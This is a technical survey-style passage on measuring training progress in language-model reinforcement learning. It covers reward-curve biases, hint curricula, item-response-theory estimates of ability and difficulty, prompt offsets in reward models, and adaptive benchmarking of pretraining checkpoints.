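| Pass rate on easy prompts | 88% | 98% |
| Pass rate on hard prompts | 5% | 27% |
| Mean reward over the whole pool | 46% | 63% |
| Easy prompts' share of surviving groups | 66% | 13% |
| Mean reward after the filter | 59% | 37% |

The policy improves on both kinds of prompt, yet the filtered curve drops by 22 points. As the policy learns to solve the easy prompts, the filter removes more of their groups from the average and keeps more groups from hard prompts. Logging rewards before the filter avoids the problem, provided the program drew the candidate prompts at random.

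### Teacher hints

A program can also change a prompt's difficulty by adding help to it. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, took 2,000 competition mathematics problems and found 147 that the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed in all of 64 attempts. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then wrote step-by-step solutions, and the small model received the first part of a solution as a hint. Before any training, the hints had this effect on the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

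| Share of the teacher's solution shown | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

The policy is the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the prompts. When a training program gradually withdraws hints, its prompts move up this table while the policy improves, so its reward curve reflects both changes.

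Zhu and Han compared three ways of withdrawing hints, each on 128 of the 147 problems. The first mixed five hint lengths in equal parts throughout training. The second, AdaBack, searched for a hint length at which the policy could learn from each problem, and lengthened the hint after failures. The third, their own Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), kept a maximum hint length for each problem and picked a random length up to that maximum at each visit. If at least half of the policy's eight answers were right, the length used became the new maximum, so the maximum never increased.

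By the end of training, about 60% of MFC's visits to problems came without a hint, compared with 40% for AdaBack. The average hint covered 9% of the solution under MFC and 20% under AdaBack. If the two methods had earned equal training rewards, the MFC policy would therefore have been doing as well with less help. Zhu and Han warn that training reward is "not directly comparable across methods" because it reflects how hard each curriculum was at a given step.

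### A fixed validation set

For a fair comparison, they tested every policy on the same 200 held-out problems, without hints, every ten steps. The hint-based methods improved faster over roughly the first 400 steps, with MFC steepest, but by step 1,200 all of them had reached about the same level as ordinary GRPO on the full 2,000 problems. The final tests, which averaged eight answers per problem, gave these pass rates:

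| Training | 200 validation problems | The 22 hardest of these | Average of nine test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 0.6% | 36.8% |
| GRPO without hints | 68.6% | 23.9% | 44.3% |
| Equal mix of hint lengths | 66.9% | 25.6% | 45.2% |
| AdaBack | 67.2% | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| MFC | 68.2% | 31.8% | 47.3% |

The 22 hardest problems are those that the untrained model failed 64 times in a row, and the nine test sets include both sets in the other columns. MFC and GRPO are practically tied on the validation problems as a whole, but MFC leads by 8 points on the hardest ones and by 3 points on the overall average. A fixed set removes the effect of changing prompts, but the ranking still depends on which prompts the developer chose. The validation set favored GRPO somewhat because its problems came from the same random draw as GRPO's training set, whereas the other methods trained only on very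 hard problems.

The validation runs during training used one answer per problem, so each score on the curve has a standard error of about 3 points. Each run produced only 200 answers, or 2% of the 10,240 produced by ten training steps. Eight answers per problem would have raised that to 16% and made the curve less noisy, but it would still have covered only 200 problems.

Developers can also track a fixed group of training problems. Zhu and Han followed all 147 initially unsolved problems through the GRPO run, without hints. The share that the policy solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then leveled off. A reward curve averaged over all 2,000 training problems would have hidden this plateau, because the 147 problems make up only 7% of the total.

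### Estimating ability and difficulty during training

A validation set covers a few hundred prompts, but a program that schedules training needs an estimate of how the policy would do on every prompt in a pool that may hold 100,000 or more. Some programs keep a running average of past results for each prompt. In Duncun and colleagues' experiments, each batch used 256 of 150,000 prompts, so under random sampling a given prompt would come up about once every 580 steps. By then its old pass rate is a poor guide to how the current policy would do. An average that mostly reflects recent results responds quickly to new ones but loses information about which prompts are harder than others. Giving older results more weight preserves that information but makes the average slower to respond.

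Duncun and colleagues' method, Factored Ability-Difficulty Estimation (FADE), replaces these averages with an item response model that it updates after every batch. The model gives the policy 32 abilities instead of one:

log-odds of success on prompt i = z_i1 θ_1 + z_i2 θ_2 + … + z_i32 θ_32 − b_i

The loadings z measure how much prompt i draws on each skill. They come from a text-embedding model, which turns the prompt's wording into a list of numbers, and they stay fixed during training. The abilities θ can change quickly, while each difficulty b changes very slowly. One update works as follows:

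1. The program multiplies the previous abilities by 0.82 and increases their uncertainty, since training has changed the policy in the meantime.
2. It forecasts the log-odds of success for the candidate prompts, and the scheduler picks a batch.
3. It compares the forecasts with the actual numbers of passes. Where the policy did better than forecast, the program raises the abilities that those prompts load on. Results count most when the forecast was near 50%, and about half as much when it was 98%.
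4. It adjusts the difficulties of the prompts in the batch to account for part of the remaining error.

The difficulties of all other prompts stay the same, but their forecasts change because they depend on the same abilities. Suppose a batch raises the estimated ability in algebra by 0.5 and leaves geometry unchanged. The forecast for an unseen prompt with a loading of 1 on algebra would then rise from 27% to 38%. With a loading of 0.1, it would rise only to 28%.

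Duncun and colleagues tested the forecasts against the results of eight fresh answers to each of 2,048 prompts at several points in a run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math, the rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.82, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for three methods that track each prompt separately. The advantage was largest early on, when most prompts had come up at most once and the correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.34 to 0.46 for the other methods. Forecasting from eight extra answers per prompt raised the correlation to 0.95 but took 42.8 GPU-hours instead of 0.06. Making abilities and difficulties change at the same rate lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.74, which supports treating them separately.

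The forecasts also helped training. Duncun and colleagues added them to four existing schedulers and kept the total number of answers equal. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 2.9 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 1.3 to 1.8 points with Llama-3.2-1B. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether the method works as well for much larger ones.

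However, a developer can't measure overall progress from the 32 abilities alone. Duncun and colleagues compute the loadings from centered embeddings, so each loading averages zero over the pool, and so does the ability part of the equation, whatever values the abilities take. If the policy gained half a logit on every prompt, no change in the abilities could represent that gain. It could enter the model only as lower difficulties for the prompts already used in the run. This does little harm to scheduling, which mainly requires identifying prompts with pass rates near 50%.

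The model could represent such a gain if it included a general ability with the same loading on every prompt. But the program would then have to distinguish a better policy from an easier batch. When a scheduler picks the prompts, the program can do this reliably only by using repeated prompts as anchor items. The main experiments made 115,200 draws from the pool of 150,000 prompts, so the average prompt came up less than once.

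The method also relies on the embeddings to group prompts that need the same skills. With random loadings, the correlation fell to 0.66, about the same as with no shared abilities. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) gives some reason for caution outside mathematics. The study embedded a model's written reasoning about each of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for AI agents and used the embeddings to predict the tasks' Rasch difficulties. The rank correlation was 0.107, and only 0.017 on benchmarks absent from the fitting data. Grouping prompts by skill is easier than predicting their difficulty, which FADE learns from results, but a developer who wants to use FADE for agents would still have to check first that the groupings make sense.

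### Following each prompt's log-odds

A confusingly similar title belongs to a paper from Meta about how to weight GRPO's advantages. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, follow every prompt's log-odds of success through training and describe the change over a stretch of the run with three numbers:

log-odds after = Λ + ν × (log-odds before) + σ × (random noise)

The shift Λ is the improvement common to all prompts. The stretch ν shows whether easy or hard prompts moved more, and the noise σ measures differences between individual prompts. If the Rasch model held exactly and only the policy's ability changed, ν would be 1, σ would be 0 and Λ would be the gain in ability. The three numbers are therefore a check on whether a single ability can describe what training did.

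Decugis and colleagues found a stretch of 1.23 for a 35-billion-parameter model trained to fix software bugs with Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With that stretch, two prompts that started 2 logits apart would end up about 2.5 logits apart. Dr. GRPO gives the most weight to prompts with pass rates near 50%, and most of the prompts started below that, so the model improved faster on the easier ones. The stretch predicted from these weights, without fitting anything to the outcome, was 1.19.

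The stretch affects how much the model gains from repeated attempts. Before training, making ten times as many attempts cut the share of unsolved tasks to roughly 41% of its previous value. After training with Dr. GRPO, it cut the share only to about 46%. Two weightings that favor harder prompts roughly preserved the original reduction. A developer who looked only at the average reward would miss this difference.

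Decugis and colleagues also compared pass rates on trained and unseen tasks. The rate rose from 44% to 74% on the training tasks and from 44% to 77% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems not used in training. Because both sets started at the same pass rate, the similar gains are good evidence that the policy learned something general and didn't just memorize its training tasks.

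In the same experiments, the policy had improved as much on tasks it was seeing for the first time as on tasks it had already trained on. This suggests that logging the reward on first visits separately is a simple way to measure progress in runs that sample prompts at random from a large pool. Each batch of new prompts is a random sample from the pool, as in the random-groups design, and the policy has not trained on any of them. The measure stops working once the run has used every prompt, or if a scheduler chooses which new prompts come first.

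### How far to trust labels of "easy" and "hard"

Developers often split a reward curve by prompt difficulty to see where the gains come from. The difficulty labels usually rest on a handful of answers per prompt. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable such labels are, using 1,023 mathematics problems and the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They labelled a problem hard if the model passed it at most 10% of the time. They then estimated the agreement between two independent rounds of testing as the number of problems labelled hard in both rounds divided by the number labelled hard in at least one.

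| Answers per problem in each round | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 40 | 81% |
| 64 | 84% |
| 128 | 88% |

They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 answers before collecting the data, and the measured agreement was slightly higher than predicted, at 85% and 87%. They project that 90% agreement would take 242 answers per problem, which is beyond the range they tested. These numbers depend on how many problems lie close to the threshold, so they would differ for another model or set of problems.

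Agreement was poor at eight answers per problem because of sampling error. With a threshold of 10%, a problem counts as hard only if none of its eight answers pass. A problem with a true pass rate of 20% therefore counts as hard 17% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 5% is missed 34% of the time. Sampling error also explains most of the apparent differences between training runs. With 32 answers per problem, agreement was 75% between separately trained policies and only 80% between two rounds of testing the same policy.

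Unreliable difficulty labels can make a policy seem to improve. If a developer picks the prompts that the policy failed on all eight attempts at the start of a run, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the policy will do better on those prompts next time without any training. More attempts reduce this effect but do not eliminate it. The untrained model had failed each of Zhu and Han's 147 problems 64 times, and it still solved 2.2% of them when it got eight more tries. Developers can avoid the problem by using one set of answers to choose the prompts and a fresh set to measure the policy's starting performance.

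*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) identified hard prompts that barely improve in training even though the policy sometimes solves them. Chakma and colleagues used their data to re-examine this claim. Because each step uses a small batch, averaging rewards over the last ten steps would have covered only 60 of the 156 prompts labeled this way. They fitted a line to each prompt's rewards over 120 steps, about seven visits per prompt, and averaged the slopes. This compares each prompt with itself, so changes in the batch mix can't produce a trend. They also logged rewards before the program dropped groups with identical scores.

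The pass rate rose by 38 points per 100 steps on easy prompts, by 11 on "learnable" ones and by 4 on those labeled unlearnable. The policy therefore improved on the last group too, but slowly. Tests of saved checkpoints with 256 answers per prompt also showed a gain on that group, of 12 to 13 points by step 120. That is more than twice what the slope implies, so the fitted lines seem to understate the total gain.

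Part of the gap between the easy and "unlearnable" groups may come from measuring in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 17.5% is 12.5 points and a rise from 50% to 80% is 30 points, but both are about 1.4 logits. A policy that improved by the same number of logits on every prompt would still seem to learn the hardest ones slowly.

Noisy labels seem to harm training less than they harm measurement. Chakma and colleagues trained policies on two versions of the problem set, one missing 5% of the usable training signal and the other missing 28%. Held-out accuracy differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

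### Whether one ability is enough

Duncun and colleagues found that algebra improved steeply during the first 150 steps of training while geometry lagged. The changes were also uneven in Zhu and Han's results, where ordinary GRPO gained 21 points on the validation problems but lost about one point on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A loss that small could be chance, but if general ability had risen as much as the mathematics scores suggest, the GPQA-Diamond score should have clearly risen too.

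Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to estimate Rasch difficulties for the questions, and split each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. If training raised a single ability, the log-odds of success should have risen by about the same amount in every group.

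Gains were largest in groups close in difficulty to the training questions. They shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions lost accuracy on easy ones. The scale can't explain this loss, because a rise in ability would increase the pass rate in every group, if only slightly.

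These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and each training set covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Reinforcement learning on a broad mix may spread its gains more evenly. Decugis and colleagues' stretch of 1.23 suggests this, since easy prompts gained more than hard ones but the improvement carried over to unseen tasks. In a run like theirs, a single ability estimate would correctly show that the policy had improved, but the measured gain would depend on the difficulty of the prompts.

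A developer can check for uneven gains by dividing the validation set by subject and difficulty and comparing the change in log-odds across the parts. Human judgments of difficulty are a poor basis for the division. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps in a solution had a rank correlation of 0.49 with Rasch difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on the harder MATH benchmark. School grade levels were also weak predictors of difficulty, so a validation set that seems balanced to the people who built it may contain few questions that are hard for the policy.

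## Reward-model scores compared across prompts

The rewards in the previous two sections mostly came from programs that check an answer against a key or run a test. No such check exists for a request like drafting a letter of condolence, so developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to give each response a numerical score. It typically learns from annotators' choices of the better of two responses to the same prompt. These choices show how responses to one prompt compare, but not how scores on different prompts should compare. The average reward can therefore rise on a new set of prompts even if the responses are no better.

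### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns preferences into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the chance that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

This is the Rasch formula with the other response's score in place of an item's difficulty. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

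Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each annotator perceives a response's true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that a response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to predict scores from the text. By contrast, on a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, the average chatbot took part in more than 26,000.

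Now add to every score a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the likelihood of the data. Two tests with no common items present the same identification problem, except that here each prompt has its own free constant. More preferences between responses to the same prompt can't determine these constants.

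A trained reward model scores all prompts with the same parameters, so its scores have some average level on each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that these levels partly reflect quality. On one set of prompts, the mean scores of a prompt's responses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the mean human ratings. But the levels also reflect factors other than quality. When 356 prompts from another set were split at the median length, all 17 reward models and AI judges gave lower average scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings of the two halves barely differed. A developer whose users started to send longer prompts could therefore see the average reward fall with no change in the policy.

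### Which comparisons an offset affects

When one reward model scores two policies' answers to the same prompts, each prompt's offset c(x) enters both average scores and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. If the policies answer different prompts, the gap between their average scores also includes the difference between the average offsets of the two prompt sets.

| Use of the scores | Effect of adding c(x) |
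|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None |
| Comparing average scores on different prompts | Shifts the gap by the difference in average c(x) |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses to many prompts | Can change which responses remain |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Can change which responses pass |

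GRPO is also immune to the offset because it subtracts each group's mean.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared five small policies on different prompts. In each of 20 trials, they randomly assigned each policy one of four prompt mixes and ranked the policies by average score. For four of the twelve reward models, the ranking always matched the one from the full set of prompts. For seven others, it differed in 7 to 12 of the 20 trials.

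Some questions require a comparison between prompts. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to give equally good answers to prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A gap in average reward between the two versions could come from the answers or from the reward model's offset for each version. They therefore score both sets of answers under the same prompt, swapping words such as "she" and "he" to match it, so that the offset cancels. The method works only for nearly identical prompts, because scoring an answer under an unrelated prompt would be meaningless.

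### Selecting responses from many prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping the best. Common benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, test only comparisons within a prompt. Poolwise is a protocol for testing the selection itself. Its main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with one annotator per response. It works as follows:

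1. The reward model scores 1,512 responses, four to each of 378 prompts.
2. The program keeps the 30% with the highest scores, which is 454 responses.
3. The result is the average human rating of those 454.

Selecting at random would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 3.20 to 3.33.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then tried to remove the prompt offsets by *reference centering*. For each prompt, they had two small language models write twelve extra responses, scored these with the reward model, and subtracted the mean of those scores, the prompt's reference level, from the scores of its four candidates. This can't change the order of the candidates within a prompt, but it made selection worse for all six reward models.

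| Reward model | Trained on | Rating before centering | Change | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu-3 | Preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
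| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The change equals the share replaced times the difference between the last two columns. The first Skywork model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection, and DPA lost about a seventh.

The loss appeared at every selection rate from 10% to 70%. It also appeared when two Claude models did the scoring, with losses of 0.10 and 0.22 points. On IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check, centering lowered the share of selected responses that complied by 6 to 11 percentage points. The effect was smaller on news summaries, where five of the six reward models selected worse summaries after centering and ArmoRM's selection was practically unchanged.

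### Why subtracting the prompt mean lowered quality

A prompt's mean score reflects both an arbitrary offset and the real quality of the responses. Suppose a developer wants to keep the four highest-scoring of eight responses. Annotators rated the four responses to an easy prompt 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the four responses to a hard prompt 2, 1, 1 and 0. If the reward model's scores equal these ratings, the developer keeps all four responses to the easy prompt, which have an average rating of 3.5. Subtracting the prompt means of 3.5 and 1 changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 for the easy prompt and 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the hard prompt. The developer then keeps two responses to each prompt, with an average rating of 2.75.

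If the reward model also adds an arbitrary 5 points to every response to the hard prompt, a developer who doesn't center the scores would keep all four of those responses, with an average rating of 1. With centering, the average would again be 2.75, which is now an improvement. Whether centering helps therefore depends on how much of the variation in prompt means is arbitrary.

On HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variation in human ratings was between prompts. Centering took 29 to 102 of the 454 places in the selection away from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, depending on the reward model. On IFEval, all six candidate responses passed on 218 of the 541 prompts and all six failed on another 54, so for half the prompts it made no difference which response the reward model ranked first, and only the choice between prompts mattered.

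The three reward models trained on preferences lost about twice as much on average as the three trained on ratings. The preference data did not determine the offsets, yet the offsets these models learned were still informative. One likely reason is that features that make one response better than another, such as completeness, also raise the scores of all responses to a prompt that most models answer well.

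HelpSteer2, a later dataset, helps test this explanation because its human ratings hardly vary between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered each score on those of the other rated responses to the same prompt. This lowered the correlation between scores and ratings by 0.08 to 0.15 for all six reward models on HelpSteer, but raised it slightly for four of them on HelpSteer2. Centering still lowered the average rating of the selected responses on HelpSteer2 by 0.01 to 0.24 points, perhaps because each prompt there has only two responses and a single other score is a noisy baseline.

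These results don't count against centering for comparing policies. A data filter should select a good answer to an easy prompt over a poor answer to a hard one, so differences in difficulty should affect its selection. A comparison of policies should remove those differences, and one way to do that is to subtract a fixed model's scores on the same prompts. But there is little evidence that this helps. In the trials with five policies on different prompts, centering raised the rank correlation with a large AI judge's rankings by at most 0.10, which could be due to chance.

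### Training a reward model on the correct level

Ratings can fix the level that preferences leave open. If a reward model trains to match human ratings h with its scores r, the average squared error over the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

mean of (r − h)² = variance of (r − h) + (mean r − mean h)²

The variance measures errors in comparing the prompt's responses with each other, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it. The last term measures the error in the prompt's level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with three versions of this loss. One used the correct mean ratings, one shuffled them among prompts, and one left out the last term. They trained each version five times on each of two sizes of the language model Qwen3, using 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. They then selected 30% of the responses to 1,123 held-out prompts.

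| Mean ratings in training | Rating of selection, 1.7 billion parameters | Pair accuracy | Rating of selection, 0.6 billion parameters | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Left out | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the reward model orders as the annotators did. Models trained without the mean ratings had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes, but models trained with the correct means selected better data in every matched set of runs. A developer who chose between these models by pair accuracy would have picked one that selects worse data. The runs with shuffled means rule out that just any extra term in the loss would have helped.

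It is still unclear whether a better-rated selection produces a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data filtered with raw scores and another on data filtered with centered scores, and neither won more than 51% of comparisons with the untrained model. Training had so little effect that the test could hardly have shown which filter was better.

Another way to fix the level is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. The predicted preference then depends on c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the data contain information about the offsets. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt and argue that cross-prompt comparisons can make reward models more effective. But annotators would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about taxes, and they may not do so consistently. Ratings may also be inconsistent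 across prompts. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in how much their ratings vary between prompts, but this may be partly because they have different responses, raters and procedures.

### Rubric criteria as test items

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging a response. If the same yes-or-no criteria apply to every prompt, they can serve as anchor items, with the responses as the test-takers. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, used this idea to evaluate search results. An AI judge compares the documents found for one query, ten at a time, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into a score θ for each document. The judge also checks every document against five criteria. The easiest is whether the document's topic is related to the query, and the hardest is whether it treats the topic in depth. A 2PL model connects the two kinds of judgment:

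log-odds of meeting criterion k = a_k(τθ + α − b_k)

All queries share the discriminations a and difficulties b, but each query has its own offset α and scale τ. The top documents for two queries can therefore have the same Bradley-Terry score but different positions on the common scale. A document with an even chance of answering its query directly is at 0.71, the difficulty of that criterion, while one with only an even chance of being on topic is at −2.57.

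Schmidt and colleagues tested the result against the grades of 46 people who had not seen the scores. The rank correlation between a query's mean score and its mean human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The calibration can't reorder the documents within a query, so the whole gain came from the offsets and scales. The scales ran from 0.86 to 2.72 over the middle 90% of queries, so a one-point gap on one query could be worth three times as much as on another. If reward models' scores vary in the same way, comparing two policies on identical prompts would cancel the offsets but not the scales, and prompts with stretched scores would count for more in the average.

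The method assumes that each criterion is equally hard for every query (no differential item functioning, or DIF). Criterion parameters from other datasets predicted the judge's answers on a new dataset well, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. The human graders answered questions designed to resemble the rubric, which probably raised the agreement. Schmidt and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbot comparisons and training rewards, but a rubric that fits every prompt would have to be very general.

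*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to rubrics in policy training. Each prompt in the data has its own rubric, and the usual reward is the share of rubric points a response earns. The paper's method instead estimates a single quality score for each response from the criteria it met, and GRPO uses this score as the reward. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording. The item model uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. With a logistic curve, two responses with the same discrimination-weighted total would always get the same score, whichever criteria they met.

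Training with this reward scored 1.7 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.2 points lower with Qwen3.5-2B. The scores are the average share of rubric criteria met on four datasets. Each result comes from a single training run, so the two small differences are indistinguishable from zero, and luck may account for part of the larger one.

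GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward, so there was little reason to expect a large gain from better reward levels across prompts. The new reward could help only by changing the order or spacing of scores for responses to the same prompt. The savings in judging were clearer. When the program chose the most informative criteria, as in adaptive testing, using half the criteria brought Qwen3.5-4B within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them.

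The quality estimates are a poor measure of progress across different sets of prompts. The rubrics share no criteria, so only the predicted difficulties link prompts, and their rank correlations with the observed difficulties were only 0.38 to 0.48. The program also updates the predictions as the policy changes but always assumes that quality is centered on zero. An improvement in the policy can therefore appear as easier criteria instead of higher quality. Yazdani and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by comparing the share of criteria each policy met on the same test prompts.

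## Fluid Benchmarking: testing successive checkpoints on different questions

Rubrics written for one prompt at a time give little basis for comparing prompts, but public benchmarks give more, because many models have answered the same questions and their results are on record. A developer can use these results to put all the questions on one scale of difficulty, then give each checkpoint only the questions that suit its ability. This *adaptive testing* is especially useful in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model starts out guessing and may end up answering most of a benchmark correctly, so a small fixed set of questions is likely to be too hard at first or too easy at the end.

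Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built and tested a method of this kind, which they call Fluid Benchmarking.

### How the test chooses its questions

The method calibrates each benchmark once and then tests every checkpoint in a loop:

1. Hofmann and colleagues fit a 2PL model to the results of 102 pretrained language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results. This gives every question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which stay fixed from then on.
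2. The program estimates the checkpoint's ability θ from its answers so far. It combines the likelihood with a prior assumption about where abilities lie, so the estimate is finite even if the checkpoint has passed everything.
3. It computes the Fisher information a²p(1 − p) of every unused question at that ability and asks the question with the most.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has asked a set number of questions.

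Suppose the bank holds four questions and the prior is a standard normal curve, so the first estimate is 0.

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at ability 0 | At 0.75 | At −0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | used | used |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The program selects the medium question first. The vague question has a difficulty of exactly 0, but its low discrimination makes it nearly useless. If the checkpoint passes the medium question, the estimate rises to 0.75 and the hard question comes next. If it fails, the estimate falls to −0.32 and the easy question comes next.

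Suppose it passes and goes on to the hard question. At an estimated ability of 0.75, it has only an 8% chance of passing, so a failure lowers the estimate only to 0.68, while a pass raises it to 1.59.

The ability estimates of an early and a late checkpoint are comparable even if the two were tested on entirely different questions, because the results from the panel of 102 models put all of a benchmark's questions on the same scale. Their pass rates are not comparable, because the program keeps choosing questions whose difficulty is near the current ability estimate. A checkpoint therefore tends to pass about half of its questions however good it is, much as in a curriculum whose difficulty rises with ability.

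### Results from six pretraining runs

Hofmann and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of six open models: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. They had left these models and their close relatives out of the calibration panel. Each run supplied 61 to 94 checkpoints, and with six benchmarks this made 2,802 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark. They used three measures of quality:

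- **Validity** is the average distance between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU (knowledge and reasoning) and HellaSwag with WinoGrande (common sense).
- **Step-to-step variation** is the sum of all the ups and downs of a training curve divided by its net change. A curve that never reverses scores about 1.
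- **Saturation** is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores, ignoring its sign. A curve that has flattened into noise has a low correlation.

To find out which part of the method helps, they also estimated ability from randomly chosen questions.

| Scoring and questions | Rank distance, 100 questions | 500 questions | Variation, 100 questions | 500 questions | Correlation with training order, 100 questions | 500 questions |
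|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random | 16.9 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Ability, random | 10.6 | 8.4 | 17.8 | 10.9 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Ability, adaptive | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 100 questions, most of the gain in validity comes from replacing accuracy with ability, which cuts the rank distance by 6.3. Choosing questions adaptively cuts it by another 1.9. Adaptive choice accounts for most of the drop in variation, reducing it by 11.7, compared with 2.0 for the ability scale. When questions were chosen at random, the ability scale made curves noisier on three of the six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it raised variation from 3.8 to 12.0, and adaptive choice then lowered it to 2.0.

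In 2024, Madaan and colleagues criticized the "false promise" of item response theory because it made training curves more erratic. Hofmann and colleagues reproduced the problem with tinyBenchmarks, which gives every model the same 100 questions. Its variation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on random questions. The adaptive version had much less variation than either, so the problem seems to come from using fixed questions.

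Hofmann and colleagues also report that testing with 500 adaptive questions worked better than measuring accuracy on the full benchmark, with a rank distance of 8.3 against 9.1, a correlation of 0.88 against 0.85, and variation of 4.9 against 23.8. The 23.8 is hard to accept at face value, because accuracy on all the questions should fluctuate less than accuracy on 500 of them, which had a variation of 10.2. A likely cause is that the variation measure divides by the net change, so a few runs that barely improved on a benchmark can dominate the average. The advantage on the other two measures is small, so it is safer to conclude that a few hundred well-chosen questions can do about as well as the whole benchmark.

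The number of questions needed also changes during training. In one test on HellaSwag, the program stopped testing each checkpoint once the standard error of its estimated ability was smaller than the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. Reaching that point took about 20 questions at the start of the OLMo1-7B run and more than 80 midway through.

### When accuracy flattens and ability keeps rising

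During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around one level, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively selected questions rose steadily.

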